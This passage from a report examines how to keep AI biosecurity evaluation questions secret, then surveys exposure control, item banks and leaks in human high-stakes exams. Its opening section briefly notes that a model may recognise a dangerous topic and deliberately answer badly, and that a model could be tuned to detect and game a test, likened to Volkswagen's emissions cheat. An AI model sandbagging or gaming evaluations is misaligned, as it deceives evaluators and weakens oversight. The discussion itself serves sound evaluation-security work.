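An enclave protects questions only while the test is running. It can't stop a writer from reusing a question in a lecture, or erase copies that may remain on developers' servers from earlier tests. The pilot avoided the problem of leftover copies by using prompts that no model had processed. A biosecurity custodian would likewise benefit most from an enclave by reserving new questions for it.

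The custodian's own computers also need protection. In the pilot, AVERI handled the prompts before encryption and read the decrypted responses, so anyone who broke into its systems could have stolen both. Large government testers are still working on this problem. In October 2026, UK AISI published an update on recent security changes to its frontier evaluations and the work still to be done.

Sending the decrypted answers to another company's model for grading would undo the protection. Select-all questions avoid this because a simple program can score them inside the enclave. Free-text answers need human graders, as in the pilot, or a grading model that runs on hardware the tester controls.

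An enclave hides the questions from the developer but not from the model, which may recognise a dangerous topic and refuse to answer or deliberately answer badly. The developer also keeps whatever knowledge it already has of how the test works. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer may use such knowledge to tune a model to score well without changing the property the test is meant to measure. They point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software recognised the known conditions of the official test and ran the emission controls properly only then. Volkswagen needed software to detect the test, whereas an AI developer usually knows when outsiders are testing its model. The developer could also prepare the model for subjects the custodian has described publicly.

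The developer could submit one version of a model for testing and release another. Enclaves can help because they let the tester record a hash of the weights. Since both sides must approve every run, the custodian can also limit how often a developer tries new versions on the same questions.

### Trusting a test that outsiders can't read

Policymakers and other researchers see only the score of a secret test and have to decide how much it means. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a public log of signed records, each linking a score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Anyone could then confirm that two models were given the same test, and users could check that they were using the version that was tested. But a hash doesn't reveal whether a question is any good, so readers also need to know what the test is like.

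In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. One of the standard's 28 criteria is that a developer publish at least one example item from each test, with a sample answer. The developer may black out sensitive parts if readers can still see how complex the task is. For full credit, it must also say whether the example is typical in difficulty and relevance. In their own example, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen and the laboratory steps but state that the question is harder than about half of the others.

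Developers weren't doing this when the standard appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. None of the reports included an example item for any chemical or biological test.

Reed and colleagues single out a private set of 33 questions in the Claude Opus 4 report. Anthropic said the questions tested knowledge of biological weapons and of particular steps in making them. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans, or whether a good answer was a broad summary or precise technical detail. A high score would be much more worrying if the questions required detailed planning. The set is also so small that a score near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage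 points either way.

Readers need to know even basic facts about a test's format to interpret its scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the virology test, in which the model chose one answer. When SecureBio required the models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers who saw only the first result might have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

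Publishing an example from the set of 33 would use up 3% of it. Reed and colleagues are surely right that publishing a single example carries far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test. The custodian can limit the damage by using the same example in every report, so that a set loses one question in its lifetime instead of one per release. It could also write an example just for publication and ask specialists who have seen the real questions to confirm that it is typical.

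MLCommons goes much further with AILuminate. According to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, there are 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. Outsiders can therefore study in detail what the prompts are like without seeing the test. A biosecurity custodian couldn't afford thousands of spare questions, and some would be too dangerous to publish. But a few practice questions about harmless organisms might give readers much of the same information.

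McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to show any details that are too sensitive for its public report to an independent body, such as a government institute, and to print that body's statement in the report. If the institute only confirms the number and format of the questions, its statement doesn't show that the answer key is right. To check the key, the institute would need its own specialists to solve a sample of the questions, which adds people who could leak them. An institute that already uses the same set could do this while showing the questions to fewer new people than an outsider would.

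## How do high-stakes exams limit how often each question is seen?

High-stakes exams limit how often each question is seen mainly by adding randomness to the software that picks the questions. If the best question for a candidate would also go to too many other people, the software sometimes skips it and uses the next best. A question's *exposure rate* is the share of test-takers who see it. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (von Davier, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ceiling of about 20% as a common standard.

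Paper exams don't need software to limit how often each question is seen. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm CAT* (Stocking, 1993) explains that organisers of paper exams set rules for how often they reuse a test form and how often a candidate may retake the exam. A computerised exam may run all year from a single bank of questions, so someone who takes it on Monday can describe the questions to a friend who takes it on Friday.

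Carroll (2017), in *Precision-based Item Selection for Exposure Control in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, recounts how the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 20 to 30 people to take the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance exam for US graduate schools, and memorise its hard questions. Allegedly within a month, Kaplan could reproduce about 80% of the difficult questions in the bank for one part of the exam. Educational Testing Service, which runs the exam, sued Kaplan in 1995. A small group could collect so many questions because the software kept giving strong candidates the same ones.

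### How an adaptive test picks questions

An *adaptive test* adjusts its difficulty to each candidate. According to Official ASVAB's *CAT-ASVAB*, the entrance exam for the US armed forces starts everyone with a question of medium difficulty, then gives a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Candidates therefore spend little time on questions that are far too easy or too hard for them.

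To do this, the software has to place candidates and questions on the same scale. *Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The three-parameter version is

*P*(θ) = *c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability, usually on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty, *b*, is on the same scale. Its *discrimination*, *a*, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability increases around that difficulty. *c* is the chance that a candidate of very low ability gets the answer right, mostly by guessing. It is about 0.25 for an ordinary four-option question and would be about 0.07 for the select-all sourdough question.

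For example, an average candidate has a 62.5% chance (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) of correctly answering an item with *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25. The chance is 91% for a candidate one standard deviation above average and 34% for a candidate one standard deviation below.

An item's *information* measures how much the answer helps to pin down a candidate's ability. Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, gives the formula

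*I*(θ) = *P*′(θ)² ÷ [*P*(θ) × (1 − *P*(θ))]

where *P*′(θ) is the slope of the success curve at that ability. For an average candidate, the slope of the example item is 0.375, so its information is 0.375² ÷ (0.625 × 0.375) = 0.6. An item with the same difficulty and guessing chance but *a* = 1 has half the slope and only 0.15 of information.

Information adds up over the test, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Four of the weaker items therefore provide as much information as the stronger one. This is why software that selects the most informative item keeps choosing the few with high discrimination.

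The start of the test is even more predictable. The software starts every candidate at an average ability estimate, so everyone gets the same first question. The second question is one of two, depending on the first answer, and the third is one of at most four. All candidates' first four questions therefore come from at most 15 items, however large the bank is.

Han calls this way of choosing "greedy" and says real exams rarely use it without some control. In Han's simulation, 2,000 candidates each answered 20 questions from a bank of 400. Without exposure control, more than half of the questions were never used, while the software overused those with high discrimination. The unused questions had cost as much to write and check as the rest. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) makes the same point about waste, and adds that when every candidate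 gets the same small set, people can memorise and share it.

### The Sympson-Hetter method

The best-known remedy dates from 1985 and takes its name from two researchers who worked on the armed forces exam. It gives each item an *exposure parameter*, *K*, which is the chance that a candidate actually sees the item once the software has selected it. *CAT-ASVAB Item Pool Development and Evaluation*, the exam's technical account, explains how to find the right values:

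1. Choose a maximum exposure rate, *r*, and set *K* to 1 for every item.
2. Simulate the exam with a large group of imaginary candidates whose abilities resemble those of the real ones. For each question, the software selects the most informative item and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than *K*, the candidate gets the item. Otherwise the software sets it aside for the rest of that candidate's test and tries the next best.
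3. Calculate each item's selection rate, *P*(*S*). This is the share of candidates for whom the software selected the item, whether or not they then saw it.
4. If *P*(*S*) is higher than *r*, set *K* to *r* ÷ *P*(*S*). If not, set it to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new values until the highest exposure rate settles.

The real exam then uses the final values of *K*. The designers also make sure that *K* is 1 for at least as many items as the test has questions, so that no candidate runs out of questions.

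Suppose the software selects an item for 60% of candidates and the cap is 20%. The new *K* is 0.20 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.33. Out of 1,000 candidates, the software selects the item for 600, and about 200 of them see it. The other 400 get a different item.

The simulation has to be repeated because those 400 candidates need substitute items. Suppose that 250 of them get the same substitute, which the software had previously selected for 150 other candidates. The substitute's selection rate rises from 15% to 40%, so it now needs a *K* of 0.5. This moves more candidates on to a third item, and so on.

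On the earlier paper version of the armed forces exam, each candidate took one of six forms, so a typical question in the main subjects reached a sixth of candidates. The computerised exam had two question banks, so a cap of one third within each bank gave the same overall rate. The designers ran the procedure with 1,900 simulated candidates. On the reading test, the highest exposure rate fell from 100% in the first round to 54% in the second, 41% in the third and 36% in the fourth, then stayed between about 35% and 36%, slightly above the one-third target.

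Han notes that designers must recalculate the method's parameters whenever the bank changes, even by one question. This requires repeated simulations, which can be slow and don't guarantee acceptable values (van der Linden, 2003, *Some Alternatives to Sympson-Hetter Item-Exposure Control in Computerized Adaptive Testing*). The parameters also depend on the assumed mix of candidates. If the real candidates are stronger than the simulated ones, hard questions will be seen more often than planned.

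An exam with a network connection can count real exposures instead of simulating them. The simplest version withholds any item that has already appeared in more than the permitted share of tests. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) describes a more flexible version. Before each candidate starts, it randomly decides which items that person may see, with odds based on the running counts. In a simulation, these odds were stable after 1,000 candidates, and every item's exposure stayed below its target. Van der Linden and Choi, in *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, later made the method respond faster to the observed exposure rates.

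Sympson-Hetter weights are still in use, sometimes with much lower caps. For the Duolingo English Test, Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, choose each item with a probability proportional to

*w* × *I*^β

where *w* is the item's Sympson-Hetter weight and *I* is its expected information. When β is 0, information has no influence on the choice, and as β grows, the software chooses the most informative items more and more often. In 100,000 simulated sessions, the targets were 1% for all candidates together and 10% for candidates of similar ability. The highest overall rate was between 1.09% and 1.24%, a little over the target, while the highest rate at any ability level was about 6%.

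A low cap on how often each question is seen requires a large bank. If each candidate sees *n* questions and no question may be shown to more than a fraction *r* of candidates, the bank must have at least *n* ÷ *r* questions. One of Duolingo's vocabulary tasks gives each candidate 18 questions, so a 1% cap requires at least 1,800.

### Other methods and their drawbacks

The easiest alternative is to choose at random among the few most informative items. Early research for the armed forces exam used a method called 5-4-3-2-1. The software drew the first question at random from the top five items, the second from the top four, the third from the top three and the fourth from the top two. From the fifth question on, it took the top item. A later variant, called *randomesque*, draws from the same number of top items throughout the test.

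Choosing at random among the top few items needs no simulations and loses little precision if those items are almost equally good. But it doesn't cap how often an item is used, and the same highly informative items still come up too often. In one simulation of the 5-4-3-2-1 method, 72% of candidates saw the most frequently used item.

A question can also stay under an overall cap while being seen too often by candidates of similar ability. Suppose a very hard question goes to all of the strongest 10% of candidates and to nobody else. Its exposure rate is 10%, well under a 20% cap, but any of these candidates who gets a tip about it from another is certain to see it on the exam. Martha Stocking and Charles Lewis therefore developed caps that depend on ability. Test designers calculate a separate *K* for each question at each ability level, so that no group sees the question too often.

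These caps give the tightest control, but they can make scores much less precise for very strong and very weak candidates. In Han's simulation, the software divided candidates into six ability groups and applied a 20% cap within each. Errors rose sharply for candidates more than 1.5 standard deviations from average, who make up about 13% of a normally distributed population. The bank had few very easy or very hard items, and once those reached their caps, the software had to use badly matched ones, which provide much less information. The information from the example item with *a* = 2 falls from 0.6 to 0.11 if the item is one standard deviation too hard for the candidate.

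Hua-Hua Chang and Zhiliang Ying proposed saving the most discriminating items for late in the test, when the software's estimate of the candidate's ability is more accurate. In Han's example, the designers of a nine-question test sort a bank of 90 items by discrimination into three groups of 30. The first three questions come from the least discriminating group, the next three from the middle group and the last three from the most discriminating. Within each group, the software picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate.

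Using the best items at the start of a test gains little, because their difficulty is often far from the test-taker's ability at that stage. When difficulty matches ability exactly, an item with *a* = 2 gives four times as much information as one with *a* = 1. When both items are one standard deviation too hard, it gives only about 26% more (0.111 against 0.088).

This method, called *a-stratification*, spreads use more evenly across the bank, but it has no built-in cap on how often any single item is used. It also needs a fixed test length and a large bank. Discriminating items are often harder, so the last group may have too few easy questions for weaker candidates. Designers can correct this by balancing the difficulty of the groups. Researchers disagree about how much precision the method loses. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea say in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling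 item exposure in computerized adaptive testing* that it maintains efficiency, while Georgiadou and colleagues report somewhat lower efficiency than with greedy selection.

### How many questions do two candidates share?

An exposure rate describes one item, but a candidate who hopes for tips cares about how much of the whole test a friend has already seen. Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, worked out how the two are related. For a bank of *N* items and a test of *n* questions, the average share of questions that two candidates have in common is

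overlap = (*N* ÷ *n*) × *S*² + *n* ÷ *N*

where *S*² is the variance of the items' exposure rates. The formula is an approximation that becomes very accurate when many people take the test.

If a question's exposure rate, the fraction of candidates who see it, is *r*, two randomly chosen candidates both see it with probability *r*². Adding up *r*² over the bank gives the expected number of questions they share, and dividing by the exam length *n* gives the expected fraction of the exam they share. Each candidate sees exactly *n* of the bank's *N* questions, so the average exposure rate is *n* ÷ *N* however the exam selects them. The selection method can change only how evenly exposure is spread, and the more uneven it is, the more questions two candidates share on average.

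If a test draws 30 questions from a bank of 300 and every question is used equally often, two candidates share three questions on average, an overlap of 10%. If the exposure rates instead have a standard deviation of 0.15, the variance is 0.0225 and the overlap rises to 10 × 0.0225 + 0.10 = 32.5%, or almost ten questions.

Chen and colleagues cite a guideline of no more than 15% overlap for college admission exams. To meet it with a bank ten times as long as the test, the standard deviation of the exposure rates must stay below about 0.07. For comparison, adaptive tests of AI models in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) had overlaps of 13 to 24%.

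A cap on exposure also limits the average overlap, which can't exceed the highest exposure rate. But the software can stay under the cap without using the whole bank. In the example with 300 items, a 20% cap allows the exam to use only 150 items, each seen by a fifth of candidates. The overlap is then 20%, twice the minimum. *Controlling item exposure and test overlap in computerized adaptive testing* extends the Sympson-Hetter method to limit the variance of the exposure rates as well as their maximum.

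Duolingo measures unevenness differently. Von Davier and colleagues calculate how many complete tests a bank could supply without repeating a question, then reduce that number according to how unevenly the software uses the questions. A bank that could in theory supply 40 tests may count as only ten if the software draws mostly on a small group of questions. In Sharpnack and colleagues' simulations, a bank with a theoretical maximum of 595 tests had an adjusted total of about 300.

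### Comparing the methods

The table shows simulation results from S. Chang's 1998 dissertation, as Chen and colleagues report them. Each candidate answered 30 questions from a bank of 360, so the lowest possible average overlap was 8.3%. The Sympson-Hetter method had a target maximum exposure rate of 10%.

| Method | Highest exposure rate | Average overlap | Largest overlap between any two candidates |
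|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| 5-4-3-2-1 | 72% | 36% | 100% |
| Sympson-Hetter | 14% | 10% | 60% |
| Caps that depend on ability | 10% | 9% | 33% |

The 5-4-3-2-1 method barely reduced the average overlap. Sympson-Hetter brought it close to the minimum, but at least one pair of candidates still shared 18 of their 30 questions. The average includes many pairs of candidates with very different abilities, who would share few questions anyway, so two strong candidates from the same preparation course are likely to share more than average.

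When Chang doubled the bank to 720 items, the overlap without control fell only from 37% to 34%. With Sympson-Hetter it stayed at about 10%, although the minimum possible overlap had halved to 4.2%, because the software can meet the cap without using most of the new items. Caps that depend on ability made better use of the new items, and the overlap fell to 6%.

*A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model* (Leroux, Lopez and colleagues, 2013) looked more closely at unused items in simulated exams. Exams with no exposure control, with randomesque selection and with Sympson-Hetter all used about 52% or less of a large item bank and 80% or less of a small one. A fourth method, *progressive-restricted*, used almost every item in both. Methods of this type choose items largely by chance at the start of the test, give more weight to item information later, and withhold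 any item that has reached its exposure cap. Progressive-restricted also had the lowest overlap, with precision similar to the others.

Sympson-Hetter can leave less than half of the bank unused. Chen and colleagues report a simulation of a 20-question test drawn from 360 mathematics questions. Without any controls, 61% of the questions went unused. Sympson-Hetter with a 20% cap, combined with a rule that balanced the topics, reduced this to 22%. The simulation had equal numbers of candidates at seven ability levels, from extremely weak to extremely strong. Real candidates cluster near the average, so a real exam would probably use fewer of the very easy and very hard questions.

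### The cost in precision

Every method that skips the most informative item loses some precision, and the loss depends on how good the next items are. If the software has to use items with *a* = 1.8 instead of equally well-matched ones with *a* = 2, each gives 19% less information and the standard error rises by 11%. The test would need about 23% more questions to make up for this.

The loss can also be small. The designers of the armed forces exam simulated it with and without a cap of one third, using 500 candidates at each of 31 ability levels. The loss was very small at every level in arithmetic. In reading, it was more noticeable among candidates of average ability, with no loss or even a slight gain at the extremes. The designers concluded that such an exam needs plenty of good questions of medium difficulty, because the caps restrict those most. They had already added questions to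 the arithmetic and vocabulary banks to make them precise enough.

Even with the caps, the adaptive exam was more reliable than the paper one, meaning that the same simulated candidates' scores on two attempts were more closely correlated. In arithmetic, the correlation was about 0.92 for 15 adaptive questions from the enlarged banks and 0.89 for 30 questions on paper. These simulations assume that the statistical model describes candidates correctly, but the designers acknowledge that real exams almost certainly violate its assumptions to some extent.

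The effect of very low caps on precision is harder to judge. Sharpnack and colleagues found correlations of 0.83 to 0.90 between estimated and true ability in a four-and-a-half-minute vocabulary test. But they compared two selection rules under the same caps, so their results don't show how much the caps reduce precision.

An exam can also choose questions at random instead of adapting to each candidate. Carroll cites an estimate by the statistician Howard Wainer that the test would then have to be about 30 to 40% longer to be equally precise, so a 30-question test would need about 40 questions. With a bank of 300 questions, two candidates would share about 13% of their questions, compared with 32.5% in the uneven example above.

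## How do exam programmes keep their question banks stocked?

Exam programmes restock their banks by mixing new, unscored questions into ordinary exams and keeping those that perform well. They rotate questions in and out of use so that each one lasts longer, and withdraw those that leak or go out of date. A shortage of candidates to try out new questions often limits the supply as much as a shortage of writers.

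### From draft to scored question

Question development for the NCLEX, the US nursing licence exam, follows a typical sequence. A test plan sets the share of questions on each topic. According to NCSBN's *NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), nursing instructors write the questions, and a separate panel of practising nurses checks that each one is accurate and reflects the work of a newly qualified nurse.

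Candidates then answer the new questions during their exams, but these answers don't affect who passes. This is called *pretesting*. Once enough candidates have answered a question, analysts calculate its difficulty, a step called *calibration*. Questions that meet the programme's statistical standards can count towards scores in later exams. Pretesting can also reveal faults that reviewers miss. For example, if strong candidates do no better than weak ones on a question, its wording may be ambiguous or its answer key wrong.

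Many questions fail at this stage. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of US schoolchildren, rejects about half of its new items after trying them on pupils, even though the items have already passed expert review. It needs about 300 new items a year, so its contractor has to write about 600, according to the National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022). Staff can revise a rejected item and try it again. OpenAI also kept only about half of the protocols for TroubleshootingBench, but in that case specialists rejected the rest.

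A pretest needs many candidates because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of difficulty. If half of 300 candidates answer a question correctly, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points. The number of candidates therefore limits how fast a bank can grow. Saiar (2020), in *How many items are needed to create an exam*, describes an exam with 1,500 candidates a year, each of whom answers 80 scored questions and 20 unscored ones. That yields 30,000 unscored answers, enough to try 100 new questions on 300 people each. If half of those questions fail, the bank gains 50 a year, however many writers the programme hires.

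NITE, the institute that runs Israel's university entrance exam, has a bank of about 15,000 items. It can pretest and build at most 12 new test forms a year because the country has too few candidates for more (NITE, 2018).

### Working pools, rest and retirement

Programmes that run an exam all year don't use their whole question bank at once. Gu (2007), in *Designing Optimal Item Pools for Computerized Adaptive Tests with Exposure Controls*, distinguishes the master pool of all questions from the smaller operational pools that the software draws on during exams. Someone who copies an operational pool gets only part of the bank.

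In a chapter of *Elements of Adaptive Testing* (van der Linden and Glas, 2010), Lawrence Rudner describes how the Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC) kept the question bank stocked for its business-school entrance exam, the GMAT. Rudner was in charge of research at GMAC. The GMAT had more than 200,000 candidates a year, and its bank had grown steadily from about 9,000 items in 1997. Rudner considers 600 to 1,000 items a realistic size for one working pool. GMAC used several pools at the same time, assigned them at random, varied them by region and replaced them often.

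Software builds a pool by picking items that fit the test plan and leaving out near-duplicates. Analysts then simulate the exam with the expected mix of candidates, and add or replace items wherever the scores would be too imprecise. GMAC also limits how many items a new pool may share with any earlier one, and rests items before reusing them. Resting items matters because 61% of people who retake the exam do so within three months. The NCLEX protects against repeats more directly, with software that never shows candidates an item from their earlier attempts.

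Rudner would keep a good item in use, however old it is, as long as it performs as it did when new and hasn't leaked. In *Some Useful Cost-Benefit Criteria for Evaluating Computer-based Test Delivery Models and Systems*, Luecht (2005) says that programmes also lose items because the content becomes dated, or because candidates memorise them easily and share them online. A programme can return a heavily used item to the master pool and leave it unused for a long time, or publish it as practice material.

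### How large does a bank have to be?

Saiar's method for sizing a bank needs only three numbers:

bank size = candidates × questions per candidate ÷ maximum views per question

If 1,500 candidates each see 100 questions, and each question can be shown at most 500 times, the bank needs 300 questions. Of these, 240 are needed for the 80 scored questions on each exam. At 50 new questions a year, replacing those 240 would take about five years.

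Saiar's limit is 500 views per item per year. If the limit covered an item's whole life, the exam would use up its bank and need 240 new scored questions every year, almost five times as many as its pretests could supply.

Published rules of thumb give very different bank sizes, mainly because some describe one working pool and others the whole bank. The table applies them to a 40-question test, the length Gierl and Lai (2013) use in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*. The rules were collected from earlier work by Gu and by Gierl and Lai.

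| What the rule covers | Rule | Items for a 40-question test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank for a paper exam | 10 items for each one used | 400 | Gu |
| One working pool for an adaptive exam | 6 to 12 times the test length | 240 to 480 | Gu |
| Whole bank for an adaptive exam held twice a year | At least 2,000 items | 2,000 | Gierl and Lai |
| Whole bank to start an adaptive programme | 3,800 to 21,000 items | 3,800 to 21,000 | Gu |

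Exposure caps explain much of the size rule for working pools. If no question may be shown to more than 20% of test-takers, the pool must hold at least five times as many questions as each test. The pool also needs easy, medium and hard questions on every topic. The bank has to be larger still because it supplies several pools, some of them temporarily out of use. A bank of 2,000 questions would fill between four and eight pools of the size in the table.

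In the 2010–11 school year, Delaware pupils took a 50-question adaptive maths test three times, and the software was meant to avoid repeating questions. Each pupil therefore needed 150 different questions, and the pools held only 152 to 225. Zhang, Lau and Wang (2013), in *Influence of Item Pool Characteristics on Repeated Measures for Student Growth*, judged these pools far too small.

The pools were also badly balanced. In grade 10, the test plan called for 44% geometry items, but they made up only 25% of the original pool. Over the year, 84% of the geometry items had an exposure rate of 90% or more. The grade 3 pool had more data and probability items than it needed, and 43% of them had an exposure rate of 5% or less. The pool was short of particular kinds of items, so just adding more items would not have solved this.

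Repeat attempts use up a small bank quickly. GMAC simulated a 24-question practice version of the GMAT that never showed anyone the same question twice. A bank of 48 questions with an average discrimination of 1 ran out after two attempts, and the test's reliability fell from 0.90 on the first to 0.83 on the second. With 288 similar questions, reliability was still 0.89 on the fifth attempt.

### What does an exam question cost?

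Gierl and Lai quote a cost of $1,500 to $2,500 per item, taken from Rudner's GMAT chapter. At that rate, a bank of 2,000 items would cost $3 million to $5 million. Rudner presumably knew what GMAC paid, but the chapter gives no breakdown, so readers can't tell whether the figure includes pretesting or rejected drafts.

The similar range of $1,000 to $2,500 is what NAEP pays to write and review one multiple-choice item, according to the National Academies' 2022 report. NAEP pays $1,500 to $3,500 for an item with a written answer and $6,000 to $20,000 for an item in a scenario-based task. The average is about $3,700 per item.

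Trying out a NAEP item on pupils costs far more, about $36,500 on average, though this probably includes some fixed costs. Half of the items fail, so each usable one costs about $80,000 on these figures.

NAEP is unusually expensive. Including trials, the National Academies' panel put the typical cost of a question in other programmes at between a few hundred dollars and just under $3,000, and Luecht put it at several hundred dollars to more than $1,500. An exam with paying candidates can add trial questions to its ordinary sessions instead of organising separate trials. Both ranges overlap with the lower part of the $700 to $11,950 range estimated earlier for a biosecurity question.

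Programmes have badly underestimated how many questions they would need. An opinion piece in Education Week (1995) warned that adaptive exams needed many thousands of questions, while two or three new paper forms a year needed fewer than 500. That year GMAC approved an adaptive GMAT. Its contractor, Educational Testing Service (ETS), had expected the existing bank to be almost large enough and the change to cost $4 million to $7 million. In mid-1996 ETS admitted that it had substantially underestimated how many new questions it would need. The final bill, which also covered new computer systems, was nearly $11.7 million, almost all of GMAC's cash reserves.

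### Three leaks and the responses to them

In December 1994, Kaplan told ETS that Kaplan employees had memorised much of the computerised Graduate Record Examination (GRE). In the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), Kaplan's GRE director said that the employees had simply remembered what they could, and that giving each person ten questions to memorise would have been more efficient.

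The paper GRE was held only four times a year, with new questions each time, while the computerised version ran almost every day and reused its questions. ETS suspended the computerised version for the last week of December and changed the software so that each question would reach a smaller share of candidates. The change made memorising the bank harder, but candidates could still pool what they remembered.

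Candidates shared memorised questions on a much larger scale in East Asia. In August 2002 ETS announced that they had been posting GRE questions on Chinese and Korean websites. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reports that average verbal scores had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. According to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*, ETS had compared score changes in 40 countries and found significant rises only in places where candidates used these sites.

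A 100-point rise in a national average suggests that cheating was very common. If each cheater gained 200 points and nothing else changed, half of China's candidates must have cheated.

ETS withdrew the computerised GRE from mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, where about 55,000 people took it each year. It introduced a paper exam there on two dates, which would never repeat a question, according to the South China Morning Post's *Students angry at US test changes*. ETS later planned to extend that policy worldwide, using each question once and starting the exam everywhere at the same moment, according to Times Higher Education's *Cheats force rejig of US test*. ETS cancelled the redesign in April 2007, as The Polytechnic reported in *GRE exam changes cancelled by ETS* (2007), and kept the continuous computerised exam outside those four markets. The four markets got a fully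 computerised GRE again in August 2011, according to Yun (2011) in *ETS offers taker-friendly revised GRE test*.

In the GMAT leak, the website ScoreTop charged $30 a month for access to what it presented as current GMAT questions, some of them posted by users who had just taken the exam. GMAC sued, and in June 2008 a US court awarded it about $2.3 million. GMAC also seized a hard drive with users' names and payment records, and investigated 6,000 scores from 2004 to 2007.

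GMAC cancelled the scores of 84 people, according to its *Graduate Management Admission Council Completes Investigation of GMAT Test Takers* (2008). Twelve had posted live questions, and GMAC barred them for at least three years. The other 72 had written on the site that they recognised questions in their exam, and GMAC allowed them to retake it. More than 500 scores were affected in all, according to Fox News' *GMAT Scores of MBA Hopefuls Tossed After Cheating Web Site Shut Down*.

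It is unclear how much ScoreTop helped its users. GMAC later concluded that the site had very few live questions, that its owner had invented many of the testimonials and that most users gained little or nothing. But *Business school test maker seeks Web cheaters* (HeraldNet) reports that GMAC's earlier lawsuit quoted a user who said they had seen 10 to 12 questions word for word. GMAC had reason to stress the harm in court and to play it down to future candidates.

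A large question bank helps protect against leaks mainly if the programme changes its working pools before the leaked questions reach many candidates, because each candidate's questions come from one pool. Suppose a site had 100 questions from a current pool of 800. A candidate who answered the GMAT's 78 multiple-choice questions from that pool would see about ten of them. If the 100 questions were instead scattered across a bank of 9,000 and the candidate's questions were drawn from the whole bank, the candidate would see about one. In GMAC's *Courts Give Graduate Management Admission Council Domain Name Ownership, Hard Drive*, Rudner argued that users were extremely unlikely to see a leaked question because the bank had thousands, which is too strong a claim when candidates' questions come from a single pool.

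### How programmes detect leaked questions

When a question leaks, the share of candidates who answer it correctly suddenly rises. Suppose 40% normally get it right. If a fifth of candidates have memorised the answer, the share rises to 52%. With 100 recent answers, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so analysts could barely distinguish this rise from chance. With 300 answers, the margin is about six points and the rise is clear, but by then 300 more people have seen the question.

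An adaptive exam complicates the comparison because it gives hard questions mostly to strong candidates. Analysts therefore compare candidates' results with what the statistical model predicts for people of their ability. GMAC had the most success recalculating the difficulty of a whole pool of questions at once, and found that the difficulty of very few questions had changed by more than the measurement error.

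Guo and Wang (2005), in *CAT Scale Stability*, used a more controlled method for 31 GMAT maths items. They gave the items to random samples of candidates, calibrated the items at two different times, and used a simulation to estimate how much change chance alone would produce. A change larger than that still doesn't prove a leak, since a question also becomes easier if schools start teaching its topic better.

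Answer times can provide further evidence. Someone who has memorised a hard question may answer it correctly in ten seconds, when others of similar ability need ninety. One quick answer proves little, so analysts look for several from one candidate, or for many candidates answering the same question quickly. A careful cheat can defeat this check by waiting before answering.

Searching for copied questions online is more direct than statistical analysis and can reveal a leak earlier. By 2010 GMAC had more than two full-time staff who monitored the internet, documented copied questions and pursued the people responsible. In the ScoreTop investigation, GMAC combined both kinds of evidence by comparing data from the website with its registration and exam records.

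### Templates and language models

*Automatic item generation* uses software to produce many questions from one template. Gierl and Lai divide the work into three steps. Specialists write the template, often from an existing question, and mark the parts that can change. They then list the possible values for each part and the rules for combining them. Software then fills the template with every permitted combination.

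The sourdough question could become a template with three kitchen temperatures, four fermentation times and two kinds of starter, which gives 24 versions. The specialist would have to write rules for working out the right answer to each version and for excluding combinations that make no sense, such as a dead starter that produces a light, airy loaf.

Gierl and Lai's example, from a medical licensing exam, asks candidates to diagnose and treat a hernia. The software can change the patient's age, gender, pain, the location of the problem, how suddenly it began, the examination findings and the white blood cell count. These details depend on one another, so the software needs rules to keep each case medically consistent.

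Questions from a simple template often look alike, and test developers mock them as "clones" or "Franken-items". As with Meta's templates for cyber challenges, one leaked version may give away the rest. More complex templates let the software change larger parts of the question, so the versions vary more.

Templates take effort to build, so they save money only if the programme needs many similar questions. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Automatic Item Generation* put the break-even point for school maths at 173 to 247 questions within a narrow content area, according to the National Academies. NAEP needs only a few questions in each area, so the National Academies panel saw limited use for full automation in that programme.

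Templates may save more on pretesting than on writing. If a programme knows how each changeable part of a template affects difficulty, it can estimate the difficulty of a new version without trying it on candidates. The panel recommended that NAEP do more of its review and quality control on templates instead of individual items.

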